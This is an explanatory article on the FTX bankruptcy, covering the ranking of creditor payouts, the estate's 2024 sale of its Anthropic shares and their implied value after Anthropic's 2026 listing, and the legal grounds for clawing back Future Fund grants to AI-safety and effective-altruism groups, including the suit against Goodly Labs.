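# The FTX bankruptcy, its Anthropic shares and its grants to AI safety and effective-altruism groups

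## The bankruptcy case and FTX's money in AI

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange in the Bahamas that Sam Bankman-Fried founded in 2019. By 2022 it had more than a million users and was the third largest in the world by trading volume. It failed that November and filed for bankruptcy in Delaware under Chapter 11, the part of US bankruptcy law that lets a company reorganise or sell its assets under a court-approved plan. FTX still held shares in the AI developer Anthropic that it had bought for $500 million. Its charity had also made grants, some to groups working on AI safety or belonging to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good.

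### The collapse and the court

Bankman-Fried also owned most of the trading firm Alameda Research, which he had co-founded in 2017. FTX's terms of service forbade it to lend its customers' deposits, but it lent them to Alameda. According to press accounts at the time, more than half of the customers' money went to Alameda after it made heavy losses in May and June 2022. Alameda used the money to make investments and repay its lenders. Lawyers call this commingling, which means mixing customers' deposits with a company's own money until nobody can tell whose money bought which asset.

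The run on FTX began with a report on 2 November 2022 in the trade publication CoinDesk that about 40% of Alameda's $14.6 billion in assets consisted of FTT, a token that FTX itself issued. A few days later the head of the rival exchange Binance announced that it would sell its FTT, worth about $529 million. The token's price collapsed, and customers withdrew about $6 billion until FTX could no longer pay them. Binance agreed to buy the company on 8 November but backed out a day later. The accounts had a shortfall of about $8 billion. On 11 November FTX, Alameda and more than a hundred affiliates filed for bankruptcy.

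A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. An appeals court upheld the conviction and the 25-year sentence in June 2026, and in September he asked the Supreme Court to take the case, according to EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026).

A company that has itself filed for bankruptcy is a debtor. Everything the debtors owned when they filed makes up the estate, which its managers run for the benefit of creditors. The petition date is the day a debtor filed. This was 11 November 2022 for all the FTX debtors except West Realm Shires, which filed three days later.

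John J. Ray III, who had overseen the liquidation of the energy company Enron, replaced Bankman-Fried as chief executive at the time of the filing. In his first declaration to the court, he wrote that he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls". Much depended on his judgement, since the managers of an estate decide what to sell and whom to sue. Judge John Dorsey, who had handled the case from the start, found Ray "completely independent" of the old management and refused a Justice Department request for another investigation of the collapse, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *FTX Bankruptcy Judge Denies Watchdog’s Request for Independent Probe*.

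Dorsey approved the plan before he left the case. Karen Owens then succeeded him as chief judge on 1 March 2025, when he cut his caseload to look after his health, according to the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware's *Designation of Chief Judge Karen B. Owens* (2025). She had the FTX case by 7 May 2025, because her name is on a draft order of that date, which Dikshit, a member of the public, attached to a letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Bloomberg Law's *Delaware Bankruptcy Judge Dorsey, Who Oversaw FTX Case, Dies* (2026) reported that Dorsey died of cancer in April 2026.

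### What a customer's claim was worth

Most FTX customers had held coins, but bankruptcy law values every claim in dollars as of the petition date, and Dorsey applied that rule to crypto in an order of February 2024. FTX filed its petition during a crash in coin prices that its own failure had deepened. Solana, one of the larger cryptocurrencies, traded at $16 that day and at about $177 in early April 2024, according to Rowe (2024), in *FTX just sold nearly $2 billion of SOL at a steep discount*. A customer with 100 Solana coins therefore had a claim for $1,600, although buying the same number of coins in April 2024 would have cost about $17,700.

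Customers objected strongly to petition-date valuation. Sunil Kavuri, who had lost money on the exchange, told the court at Bankman-Fried's sentencing that the coins belonged to the customers, so the gains should too. He rejected the idea that customers were unsecured creditors. The distinction matters because petition-date valuation applies to people who are owed money, while someone whose property is held by another can ask for the property itself, whatever its current value.

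The plan resolved this question by settlement. In *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law and Order* (US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware, 8 October 2024), Dorsey approved a compromise of all disputes over commingling, the tracing of assets to particular sources of money, and whether the exchanges' holdings belonged to the estate. He also found that the cash and coins on the exchanges were estate property, and that even if some were not, the court could still distribute them under the plan. Kihyuk Nam and others appealed. Ambro (2025), in *Opinion and Order*, upheld the plan's approval in two pages, largely by adopting the bankruptcy court's reasoning.

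In the rule's favor, it treats everyone alike, whether they held dollars, Solana or a coin that later became worthless, and it would have protected customers if prices had kept falling. But because prices rose, the estate could pay every claim "in full" and still leave many people with a fraction of what they would have had.

### Who gets paid, and in what order

The October 2024 order also treated most of the debtors as one entity when paying creditors. Dorsey found their assets and debts "so scrambled" that separating them would cost too much and hurt every creditor. On 3 January 2025, what remained of the estate, including its lawsuits, passed to the new FTX Recovery Trust, which makes the payments.

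FTX (2024) set out the ranking in its *First Amended Joint Chapter 11 Plan of Reorganization*, the August draft of the plan. A further version followed in September, but Dorsey found that none of the changes made after creditors received their ballots materially affected anyone's treatment. Customers of the international exchange, FTX.com, have a pool of assets set aside for them, and customers of the American exchange, FTX.US, have another. Case costs and certain taxes come out of these pools first. A general pool serves everybody, and takes in whatever the customer pools have left over. Money in it goes out in this order:

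1. the costs of the case, priority taxes and secured loans;
2. small claims by non-customers, with interest;
3. customers, who get 66% of the next money towards the shortfall in their own pools;
4. other unsecured creditors and crypto lenders, who share the rest with customers in proportion to what each is still owed;
5. any part of the customers' claims still unpaid;
6. interest since the petition date, for customers, lenders and other unsecured creditors;
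7. the US tax authority (the IRS) and other government agencies, for claims that they agreed to place behind everyone else's;
8. FTX's preferred shareholders, then investors with certain legal claims over their shares, then ordinary shareholders.

Holders of FTT get nothing.

Customers earn interest at the plan's Consensus Rate, which is up to 9% according to FX News Group's *FTX submits plan of reorganization at Court*. Other unsecured creditors get the lower of that rate and their contract rate, unless the court sets or the parties agree on a different rate.

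The estate could pay creditors interest only because government agencies agreed to let creditors be paid first. The IRS had claimed $24 billion, more than the estate would ever hold. It settled for $200 million in cash and a further claim of $685 million that ranks behind the creditors, according to Sullivan & Cromwell, the estate's law firm, which negotiated the deal. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the state attorneys general also agreed to wait until creditors were paid.

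Any surplus thus goes first to government agencies and then to shareholders. Axios' *FTX may be able to repay all customers and creditors* noted that venture capital firms such as Sequoia and Paradigm had put around $2 billion into FTX and had long since written it off. An agency other than the IRS may redirect its payment to a supplemental fund for customers and the crypto lenders. Apart from that fund, customers can receive no more than the petition-date value of their claims plus interest, however well the estate's assets sell.

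On the day Dorsey approved the plan, FTX projected that between $14.7 billion and $16.5 billion would be available to distribute. It expected 98% of creditors by number to get about 119% of their claims within 60 days after the plan took effect. These creditors had small balances, which the plan calls convenience claims and pays first. The extra 19% is roughly equal to 9% a year from November 2022 to early 2025. If the customer with 100 Solana coins was among them, they received about $1,900 for their $1,600 claim. For the remaining customers and unsecured creditors, Paul Hastings, a law firm that advised the unsecured creditors, gave a range of 119% to 143%.

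According to SolanaFloor's *FTX Recovery Trust to Distribute $2.2B in Fourth Payout*, the trust paid about $1.2 billion in February 2025, $5 billion that May, $1.6 billion in September and $2.2 billion in the spring of 2026. FTX (2026) then announced a fifth payout of about $900 million, starting on 31 July 2026, which brings the total to about $11 billion. LCX, a crypto exchange with a news service, gave the same estimate at the time. EconoTimes reported that after the fifth round, customers with approved claims had received 105% of them, other unsecured creditors and lenders 103%, and holders of convenience claims 120%. These rates exclude people whose claims were still in dispute. The trust had therefore repaid the larger creditors the debt itself and only a small part of the interest.

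Even so, the trust scheduled a first payment to preferred shareholders for 29 May 2026, two months before the fifth payout. In the August ranking, these shareholders come after all interest and all government claims, so the money probably came from outside the general pool.

### The Anthropic shares and the Future Fund

FTX's money reached the AI field in two ways, and the larger sum was an investment in Anthropic. Bankman-Fried put in $500 million when, according to Axios, the company was valued at $3.4 billion. That implies an initial stake of roughly 13% to 15%, depending on whether the valuation already included the new money. The shares became part of the bankruptcy estate on the petition date, and the estate sold them in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *FTX Estate’s Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026).

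The rest was charity from the FTX Foundation, the philanthropic arm of Bankman-Fried's businesses. In February 2022 the Foundation launched a grant programme called the Future Fund. According to ABI's summary of Reuters reporting, the programme supported work to "improve humanity's long-term prospects" with money that came mainly from Bankman-Fried. It did not disclose an endowment, but it planned to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year, which would have made it a very large funder in a small field.

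The fund lasted nine months. The most often quoted figure for its size, which also appears in ABI's summary, is $132 million across 262 grants and investments by June 2022, an average of about half a million dollars each. That total includes investments as well as gifts, and it covers other causes besides AI safety. University-linked research accounted for a little over $13 million of the fund's money, and at least 20 researchers at leading universities had grants of more than $100,000 each. By the start of September the fund's commitments had grown to $160 million.

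On 11 November, the day of the bankruptcy filing, the Future Fund's staff announced that they had resigned and that the fund would probably be unable to honour its commitments. Some researchers never received the money they had been promised, while others who had been paid began trying to return it before a court could order them to. The estate could seek to recover only money that had been paid out, so the commitment totals of $132 million and $160 million do not show how much there was to recover.

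Both figures are small beside the $11 billion that creditors have since received, and the whole grant programme had committed less than a third of what the Anthropic shares cost. But the shares were easier to deal with, because the estate owned them and could sell them once it had a buyer and the court's permission. The grant money had been paid out before the bankruptcy filing, some of it through a foundation that was not itself a debtor, and it now belonged to other people. To get it back, the estate had to persuade the recipients to return it or sue for it in a clawback, the recovery of money that a bankrupt company paid out before it filed.

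## The sale of the Anthropic shares and their later value

The estate first tried to sell its Anthropic shares in the first half of 2023. The investment bank Perella Weinberg offered the stake to potential buyers, who spent months examining Anthropic's business. The estate halted the sale that June, according to Forkast, a crypto news site.

The delay in selling the shares helped creditors because Anthropic's valuation rose. The venture firm Spark Capital invested in Anthropic in 2023 at a valuation of about $5 billion, EconoTimes reported. At that valuation, FTX's stake was worth at most $680 million, even if it was still the original 13.56%. Amazon then invested $4 billion, and in December 2023 Anthropic sought another $750 million at a valuation of around $18 billion, according to Blockworks.

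### The motion of February 2024

On 2 February 2024 the estate asked Judge Dorsey for permission to try again to sell its Anthropic shares. It had sold none of them, but its stake had by then shrunk to 7.84% because Anthropic had issued shares to new investors, an effect called dilution.

A bankrupt company normally needs the court's approval for each large sale. The estate asked Dorsey to approve procedures in advance so that it could sell the shares together or in several lots, by auction or privately, without a full round of hearings each time. According to The Block's *FTX seeks permission to speedily sell 8% stake in Anthropic*, the estate blacked out the price it was seeking, arguing that disclosure could keep it from getting better offers. It also asked for a shortened timetable, with objections due by 15 February and a hearing on 22 February.

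The estate argued that it should be able to sell quickly because prices for young technology companies, especially AI companies, can change fast. The value of the shares had already changed a great deal since the bankruptcy filing, and the estate wanted to be able to act while demand was high, according to The Block's *Judge approves FTX plan to sell $1B stake in AI startup Anthropic*. The estate planned to work with Anthropic and to sell after the company's fundraising. That timing made sense because a funding round sets a new price and can leave some investors wanting more shares than they got.

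The estate called the sale "good and sound business", a phrase that echoes the legal test. A judge asks whether an estate's managers have a sound business reason for selling and have gone about it properly. The judge does not try to predict whether the asset would fetch more in a few years.

### The customers who claimed the shares

Four former customers objected that the shares were not the estate's to sell because FTX had bought them with customers' money, including their own. Forkast reported that prosecutors at Bankman-Fried's trial in autumn 2023 also alleged that the $500 million had come from customer funds. But because FTX had commingled the deposits, proving that customers in general had paid for the shares would not prove that these four had. Had they succeeded, they could have claimed the shares or the proceeds of their sale, rather than the petition-date value of their accounts.

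The parties settled the objection without deciding who was right. In a bankruptcy sale, the buyer can usually take the property free of other people's claims, and those claims then attach to the sale proceeds. Here the proceeds were going into a master account that all the FTX companies used and that also held cash from other sources, so a right to them might have been worth little once nobody could tell which dollars they were. David Adler of McCarter, the law firm that represented the four, obtained extra wording in the order to make clear that any property interest in the proceeds would attach to the selling company's interest in the master account.

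With that change, the four dropped their opposition, and Dorsey approved the procedures at the hearing on 22 February. The wording preserved whatever rights the customers had, but once the shares were sold, a customer who later proved ownership would have had a claim only to part of the cash, not to any later rise in Anthropic's value.

Nobody proved it. The four customers would have had to trace the shares to their own money, and the plan settled all such disputes. The settlement left the four to be paid in dollars like other customers, and it ended the ownership claim without a ruling on whether customers' money had given customers a right to the shares.

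### Two sales at $30 a share

In March 2024, soon after it got permission to sell, the estate agreed to sell about 29.5 million shares, two-thirds of its holding, to 24 buyers for $884 million. More than half went to ATIC Third International Investment, a company linked to Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investment fund. ATIC paid $500 million for 16.6 million shares, and the trading firm Jane Street paid $100 million for 3.3 million, according to The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*. Funds managed by Fidelity bought nearly 1.5 million shares for just over $44 million, according to Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*. The Ford Foundation also bought shares.

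Jane Street bought about 8% of the Anthropic shares that the estate sold. The purchase attracted attention because Bankman-Fried had worked at the firm before he went into crypto.

On 31 May the estate disclosed the sale of the remaining shares, about 15 million, for $452 million. The venture capital firm G Squared was the largest buyer, at $135 million.

The estate sold roughly 44.54 million shares in the two sales, both at about $30 a share, for a total of $1.34 billion. The shares had cost FTX about $11.20 each. The estate received 2.7 times what Bankman-Fried had paid, a profit of about $836 million in under three years.

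The 2024 price of $30 a share is easier to judge than the timing of the sale. If the 44.54 million shares were 7.84% of Anthropic, the $1.34 billion sale valued the whole company at about $17 billion. Press valuations at the time fell on either side of that. cryptonewz (2024), in a copy of a CoinDesk article, put Anthropic at $15 billion, which would make the stake worth about $1.18 billion. The other valuation reported was $18.4 billion, which would make the stake worth about $1.44 billion. The estate got 14% more than the lower valuation implied and 7% less than the higher one.

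A 7% discount is small for a large block of shares in a private company, because the owner cannot sell them on an exchange and buyers know the owner wants to sell. The discount may have been even smaller, because the 7.84% may not have reflected all the shares that Anthropic was issuing in its latest round. In that case, the stake was a slightly smaller part of the company by the time the estate sold it, and the price per share was closer to what other investors were paying.

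### What the shares would have been worth in November 2026

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 range it had first proposed, and the shares closed that day at $97.17, according to Phillips (2026, *Anthropic Just Finished Its First Day as a Public Company*).

Anthropic split its shares ten for one on 17 September 2026, so the 44.54 million shares that FTX once held would have become 445.4 million. At $97.17 each, those would be worth about $43 billion, not the $4.3 billion that the old share count gives. The company disclosed the date of the split in late October, when it filed for the listing, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic：于9月17日对授权、发行及流通的A类股票和N类股票实施了10比1的股票拆分* (2026), a Chinese newswire brief. The split covered Class A shares, the kind now on the Nasdaq, and Class N shares, which differ from Class A only in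 voting and conversion rights, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

FTX's holding would therefore have become about 445.4 million shares, assuming that its preferred shares, a class that investors in private companies usually receive, converted into ordinary shares at the standard one-to-one rate. Basis Desk's *FTX Anthropic Stake Hits Implied $43.3B Post-IPO* (2026), an AI-written summary of a report by the crypto outlet Decrypt, gives the holding's value at the first close as $43.28 billion, and the arithmetic is correct. This value is 32 times what the estate received.

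The later value of the shares depends heavily on the hour at which they are priced. They first traded at $111.50, according to Revell (2026) in *Anthropic makes stock market debut*. On the second day they fell back almost to the offer price before closing at $88.91, according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*.

| Moment | Price per share | Value of 445.4 million shares |
|---|---|---|
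| The estate's sales in 2024, adjusted for the split | $3.00 | $1.34 billion |
| Offer price | $83.00 | $37.0 billion |
| First trade, 19 November 2026 | $111.50 | $49.7 billion |
| First close | $97.17 | $43.3 billion |
| Second close, 20 November 2026 | $88.91 | $39.6 billion |

Other estimates of the stake's value are much larger. In October 2026, EconoTimes calculated that a 7.84% stake would be worth $117.6 billion at a hypothetical $1.5 trillion valuation, but noted that this left out any dilution after 2024. Another estimate, of $75 billion, applies the same percentage to a valuation of a little under $1 trillion.

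This method wrongly assumes that FTX would have kept 7.84%. Anthropic kept issuing shares to raise money, which would have continued to shrink FTX's percentage, as it had between 2021 and 2024. According to Zinner, Anthropic expected to net about $117 billion from the share offering at its listing and a private sale alongside it. At $83 a share, that is about 1.4 billion new shares, three times FTX's entire former holding.

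FTX's 7.84% stake would have become an estimated 2.5% of Anthropic. At $78 a share, the top of the proposed range, Anthropic would have been worth roughly $1.4 trillion, which implies about 18 billion shares, including FTX's 445.4 million. With that many shares, a valuation of $1.5 trillion works out to about $83 a share, which would make FTX's shares worth $37 billion, less than a third of the EconoTimes figure.

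To keep its 7.84% stake, FTX would have had to buy the same percentage of every new share issue. That would have cost billions of dollars, which a bankrupt company could hardly have taken from its creditors to invest in a start-up.

### Whether the estate sold too early

In a *New York Times* interview published three days before the listing, Bankman-Fried expressed frustration over the sale and criticised the administrators who took over FTX, according to Grigera Naón (2026) in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*. She describes the 2024 prices as "firesale" prices.

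The price does not support that word. Two dozen buyers in March, including a sovereign fund and one of the largest American fund managers, and another group in May all paid about $30 a share, close to what Anthropic was asking new investors to pay. Any buyer who expected the company to be worth over a trillion dollars within three years had good reason to outbid the others. Much of the growth that explains the later price also came long after the sale. Grigera Naón noted that Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the same quarter of 2026.

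A better complaint is that the estate did not have to sell everything. Dorsey's order allowed it to sell in parts and at different times. The estate told the court in January 2024 that it expected to repay customers in full, and by October it projected at least $14.7 billion for distribution, less than a tenth of it from the Anthropic shares. It made its first large payments only in February 2025, so it held the cash from the March sale for almost a year. The estate could probably have kept the last 15 million shares, passed them to the FTX Recovery Trust and still repaid what customers had lost. At the first close those shares would have been worth about $14.6 billion, more than creditors have received from all of FTX's assets so far.

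The estate had reasons to sell its Anthropic shares anyway. It could not easily distribute shares in a private company to so many customers. Creditors also had to vote on a plan in the summer of 2024, and a plan backed by cash was easier to judge than one that depended on the price of a start-up. The estate filed revised versions of that plan between 7 May and 25 June, according to the *Order Confirming Chapter 11 Plan*, so the second Anthropic sale came while it was working out how much it could promise creditors.

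The stronger reason for selling was that the creditors carried the risk of keeping the shares. Their claims were fixed in dollars, so a rise in Anthropic's value would have benefited them only until they had been paid in full with interest. If Anthropic had failed, or if enthusiasm for AI had faded, they would have lost money that the estate could have paid them. An administrator who keeps the shares in that position risks the creditors' money largely for the benefit of other people. Managers of an estate are therefore expected to sell assets at a fair price rather than hold them in the hope of a better one.

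The estate's sale of Solana coins shows how much judgments of its sales depend on the date used for comparison. Basis Desk also faulted the estate for selling between 25 and 30 million of these coins at about $64 each in 2024, because the price reached $293.31 in January 2025. The buyers got a low price because the coins were locked, meaning that their owner could not trade them until a set date. But on 20 November 2026 Solana was trading at $68.50. If the estate had waited, it would have had to choose the right time to sell while customers were asking for their money.

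The same could still happen with Anthropic. Of the six largest technology listings from Facebook's onward, five were trading below their first-day close six months later, according to Phillips. Early shareholders also often have to wait months after a listing before they can sell, so the estate might not have been able to sell its shares on the day they were worth $43.3 billion.

### Who would have received the gain

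If the estate had kept all its shares and been able to sell them at the first close, it would have had about $42 billion more than it got in 2024. Customers would have received only a small part of that extra money.

The payments so far suggest that the original claims totaled roughly $10.5 billion. Raising every creditor's recovery to 143% of their claim, the top of the range projected for customers, would cost about $4 billion more, a tenth of the gain. The supplemental fund might have added somewhat more if government agencies had passed their own payments on to it.

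Once the agencies had been paid, FTX's shareholders would have taken most of the $42 billion. The venture capital firms would have had a good chance of getting their money back. Ordinary shareholders would have been paid last, and Bankman-Fried was the largest of them. He would probably not have kept the money, because the criminal court had ordered him to forfeit $11 billion and the government could have pursued anything he received.

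A customer who lost savings on FTX could fairly object that the rules themselves are wrong. If customers' deposits paid for the shares, it is hard to see why venture capital firms or the government should have a better claim to the profit. Customers could have gained from a rise in Anthropic's value only by winning the ownership argument that the four customers had raised in February 2024, and they would have had to win it before the estate sold the shares.

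## The legal basis for reclaiming charitable grants

To reclaim grants from charities, the estate relied on fraudulent-transfer law, which lets creditors undo certain payments that a debtor made before it failed. In deciding whether a transfer was fraudulent, a court looks mainly at what the debtor intended, what it got in return and whether it could still pay its debts, rather than at the recipient's conduct. A charity may therefore have to repay a grant that it accepted honestly and has already spent.

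### Actual and constructive fraud

Section 548 of the Bankruptcy Code (Title 11 of the US Code) covers transfers made in the two years before the bankruptcy filing. A transfer is "actually fraudulent" if the debtor made it intending to "hinder, delay, or defraud" creditors. Debtors seldom admit this intent, so courts also look for "badges of fraud", which are typical signs of it such as concealment or a payment to an insider.

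Constructive fraud requires no bad intent. The estate must show that the debtor received less than "reasonably equivalent value" for the payment and that its finances were already unsound, which usually means it was insolvent, had too little capital for its business, or was taking on debts it did not expect to be able to pay. A gift by an insolvent company easily meets this test, because the company gets little or nothing back and its creditors bear the cost.

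Section 544 also lets the estate use the rights that creditors would have had under state law outside bankruptcy. The Delaware Code's *Fraudulent Transfers* covers the same two kinds of fraud but generally gives creditors four years to sue. For actual fraud, they can also sue within a year of when they could reasonably have discovered the transfer, if that is later.

Courts generally ask whether the state time limit was still running on the petition date. For most FTX companies, the federal rule reaches back to November 2020 and the four-year Delaware rule to November 2018, before FTX existed. The longer period makes no difference to the Future Fund's grants, because the programme began only in February 2022.

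### What an innocent recipient can keep

Under section 548(c), a recipient that acted in good faith can keep a payment only to the extent that it gave the debtor value in exchange. The US Code defines value as property or the satisfaction or securing of a debt. A supplier that sold FTX computers at a fair price could keep the money, even if the sale took place during the fraud. A charity that spent the same sum on research could show good faith just as easily, but it would struggle to identify any property it gave FTX.

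A charity might argue that FTX gained a better reputation in return for its grant. That is a real benefit, but it is hard to fit into the legal definition of value, which is based on property and debts, and even harder to price. The argument is also awkward for a charity accused of receiving money that was meant to improve a fraudster's image.

Congress changed the law to protect some charitable gifts from recovery by bankruptcy trustees. *House Report 105-556* says some courts had let trustees recover donations on the ground that the donors had not received reasonably equivalent value. The American Bankruptcy Institute traces the reform partly to trustees' attempts to reclaim tithes from churches. A gift to a qualifying charity does not count as constructive fraud if it was no more than 15% of the debtor's gross annual income or, if larger, was consistent with the debtor's usual giving.

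The US *Religious Liberty and Charitable Donation Protection Act of 1998* shelters some charitable gifts from being reclaimed, but it does not help FTX's grantees. It defines a charitable contribution as one "made by a natural person", which excludes gifts by companies and by the FTX Foundation. It does not protect even an individual's gift against a claim of actual fraud.

Once a court has undone a transfer, section 550 of the US Bankruptcy Code, *Liability of transferee of avoided transfer*, lets the estate recover the property or its value from the first recipient, from anyone for whose benefit the debtor made the transfer, and from later recipients. Section 550(b) protects a later recipient who gave value for the money, in good faith and without knowing that the transfer could be undone. It also protects anyone who then receives the money from that person in good faith. A charity's employees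 and landlord are therefore protected because they gave work or office space in return, but a second charity that received part of the grant as a gift may not be.

It therefore matters whether a grantee was the first recipient or a later one. If Alameda paid the FTX Foundation, and the Foundation was a separate organisation that then paid a charity, the charity was a later recipient. It could argue that it gave the Foundation value by doing the work the Foundation existed to fund, or that the payment satisfied a binding promise. Neither argument is sure to succeed, but both are stronger than claiming to have given Alameda value. If the Foundation and Alameda were legally the same actor, the charity was the first recipient and section 550(b) does not apply.

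Charities also get little protection from the fact that FTX's creditors have already got back what they were owed. Outside bankruptcy, the Delaware Code lets a creditor undo a transfer only as far as necessary to satisfy that creditor's claim. In bankruptcy, Section 550 allows recovery "for the benefit of the estate", and the FTX estate still owes interest. Money from a charity would now go towards that interest and, if enough came in, to the government agencies next in line.

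A charity that repaid a grant would usually have no claim against FTX for the same amount. The Bankruptcy Code lets some people who return a transfer file an unsecured claim, but the claim normally restores what they gave the debtor in exchange, which for a donation is usually nothing. If charities could claim the full amount, recovering the grants would be pointless, because FTX expected to pay unsecured creditors in full with interest and the money would go back to the charities.

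### The deadline for suing

The estate also had a basic period of two years to sue under section 546 of the US Code (*Limitations on avoiding powers*). The period runs from the order for relief, which in a voluntary bankruptcy is the filing itself. For most FTX companies, it ended on 11 November 2024. This deadline is separate from section 548's two-year limit on how old a payment can be. A grant paid in March 2022 was recent enough to reclaim, but the estate still had to sue by November 2024.

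A letter demanding repayment does not pause the time limit for suing. The parties can pause it by signing a tolling agreement, in which the recipient promises not to count time spent negotiating. A charity has reason to sign because the estate might otherwise sue at once to protect its claim. A grantee that had neither signed such an agreement nor been sued by the deadline was probably safe from these claims, though grantees abroad could in theory face longer time limits under local law.

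### The suit against Goodly

The Goodly Institute, which operates as Goodly Labs, is a nonprofit focused on artificial intelligence, according to the *Memorandum Order Regarding Defendant's Motion to Dismiss the Complaint* from the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware. It received $500,000 on 8 March 2022 and $185,000 on 17 October 2022, less than four weeks before FTX filed for bankruptcy.

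Four FTX companies sued Goodly on 8 November 2024, three days before the deadline. They sued another nonprofit for about $571,000 the same day, according to OffshoreAlert's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Spartz Philanthropies* (2024). The FTX Recovery Trust later took over the Goodly case, which is an adversary proceeding, a separate lawsuit inside the bankruptcy case.

Goodly asked Chief Judge Owens to dismiss the complaint, and she ruled on 27 February 2026 without a hearing. At this stage a judge must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and ask whether they would support a claim. Her order therefore does not decide whether Goodly owes the money.

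| Count | Legal basis | What the trust must show | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Section 548, actual fraud | Intent to hinder, delay or defraud creditors | Continues |
| 2 | Section 548, constructive fraud | Too little value in return, and unsound finances | Continues |
| 3 | Delaware law, actual fraud | Much the same as count 1 | Continues |
| 4 | Delaware law, constructive fraud | Much the same as count 2 | Continues |
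| 5 | Section 550, recovery | Success on one of the first four counts | Continues |
| 6 | Unjust enrichment | That Goodly had no justification for keeping the money | Dismissed, but the trust could ask to amend it |

### Whether the money was the debtors'

Goodly mainly argued that the trust was trying to reclaim a gift made by someone other than a debtor. An estate can undo only a transfer of the debtor's property, meaning property that would have been in the estate if the debtor had not given it away. The FTX Foundation, by then renamed FTX Philanthropy, was not a debtor, and the complaint itself called it the "Transferor".

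It relied on *NewStarcom*, a 2020 decision by the federal appeals court that covers Delaware. The appeals court held that a transfer by a non-debtor does not create liability under Delaware's fraudulent-transfer law and, by extension, that federal bankruptcy law does not apply to transfers of a non-debtor's property.

The trust replied that the debtors' own money had paid for the grants, whichever account it passed through. It also argued that the Foundation was the debtors' alter ego, which means that a court may disregard the Foundation's separate legal existence and treat its acts as the debtors' own.

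Owens found enough in the complaint to support both. The same insiders allegedly controlled the debtors and the Foundation. Although Bankman-Fried had publicly promised the Foundation at least 1% of the group's fees, the insiders allegedly funded it mainly with Alameda money that they had commingled with customer deposits. It stopped operating when FTX collapsed. Most importantly for the first answer, the money for each grant allegedly left the debtors, passed through the Foundation and reached Goodly on the same day. Owens accepted that this could amount to "a single integrated transaction".

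She distinguished *NewStarcom* on its facts. The defendants in that case had bought assets from a subsidiary that was not in bankruptcy, and the complaint did not explain how any of the debtor's property had been transferred. The Goodly complaint did describe a path from the debtors' accounts to the recipient.

The same-day payments are the trust's better argument, because bank records can confirm or disprove them. But although the trust told the court that the March grant came straight from a debtor's account, Owens noted that it had not identified the account holder in its complaint, where it also described the money as passing through the Foundation.

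The alter ego theory faces more obstacles. The complaint never used the term, although Owens thought the facts implied it and that Goodly had understood this. Goodly also reserved the right to dispute whether a plaintiff can use the theory to reach a transfer in this way. Owens assumed for the purposes of the motion that this was allowed, citing a 2025 Connecticut ruling in support, and left the legal question open.

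The debtors have also treated the Foundation as a separate party. They named it as a defendant alongside several grantees in May 2024, according to PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024). Plaintiffs may argue alternative theories, but a defendant could cite that suit as evidence that the Foundation was a separate entity. In December 2025 a Delaware bankruptcy judge removed three other defendants from a $27 million clawback suit because the trust had not proved that they were alter egos of a crypto exchange holding estate assets, according to Law360's *FTX Trading Ltd*.

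### Whether the grants helped the fraud

Goodly next argued that nothing connected its grants to an intent to defraud creditors. The test for that connection came from an earlier FTX ruling, the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware's *Memorandum Opinion and Order re Motions to Dismiss* (2024). In that ruling, Judge Dorsey required a complaint to explain how the particular transfers advanced the larger scheme, and he found no such explanation for FTX's purchase of a company.

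Owens found a connection between the donations and the alleged fraud. The complaint alleged that the donations improved the insiders' public image during the fraud. She reasoned that a good image helped to hide the fraud and encouraged outsiders to invest in FTX and do business with it. This helped the company grow, and Bankman-Fried allegedly planned to use that growth to replace the missing deposits. She acknowledged that the complaint did not state all of this, but thought it "not difficult to understand".

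The reasoning is plausible for FTX's giving as a whole, but it is much weaker for $685,000 paid to one small nonprofit, and it would apply equally to almost any donation by a fraudster. One of the cases Owens cited involved a closer connection, because a company had paid for services partly to make investors believe it was successful enough to afford them. She also observed that the complaint contained no facts suggesting that the Goodly grants served a legitimate business purpose, but the trust had no reason to include any. At trial, Goodly could offer evidence that the Foundation's staff chose it for its work.

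Even if Goodly won on intent, it could still lose on the constructive fraud counts, which do not require intent. The timing of the grants may matter more for those counts. FTX paid the October grant weeks before it collapsed, but the March grant came before Alameda's heavy losses of May and June 2022. The trust may find it harder to show that the debtors were already insolvent, or close to it, in March.

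### Unjust enrichment and the case since

Goodly's innocence did matter to the last count, unjust enrichment, which is a general claim against someone who keeps a benefit without justification at another's expense. Delaware courts usually require some wrongdoing or mistake, or at least that the recipient was closely aligned with the wrongdoer. The complaint described what the FTX insiders had done and why, but the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware found that it alleged no facts suggesting that Goodly knew of the fraud or did anything wrong.

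The trust did not respond to the point about innocence. It cited a 2019 case in which an unjust enrichment claim survived on the same facts as the fraudulent-transfer claims, but the defendants there had not argued that they were innocent. Owens dismissed the unjust enrichment count and gave the trust thirty days to ask for permission to amend it. The dismissal makes little difference to the trust, since the other counts seek the same $685,000.

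No amended claim, settlement or trial had been reported by early December 2026. The trust would still have to prove where the money came from, and either the insiders' intent or that the debtors' finances were unsound on the date of each grant. It may decide not to pursue the claim. In June 2026 it dropped a far larger clawback suit, for $1.15 billion, against the crypto-mining company Genesis Digital Assets, Law360 reported.

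## What happened to the groups that had received FTX money

The estate's law firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, listed more than 1,200 charitable donations by FTX companies. It pursued the largest first, then the next largest, and worked with a second firm on the smaller ones. It decided the smallest would probably cost more to pursue than they would bring in. According to *FTX Examiner Report*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the firm explained this to an independent examiner, whom the court appointed in March 2024 after an appeals court overturned Dorsey's refusal to appoint one.

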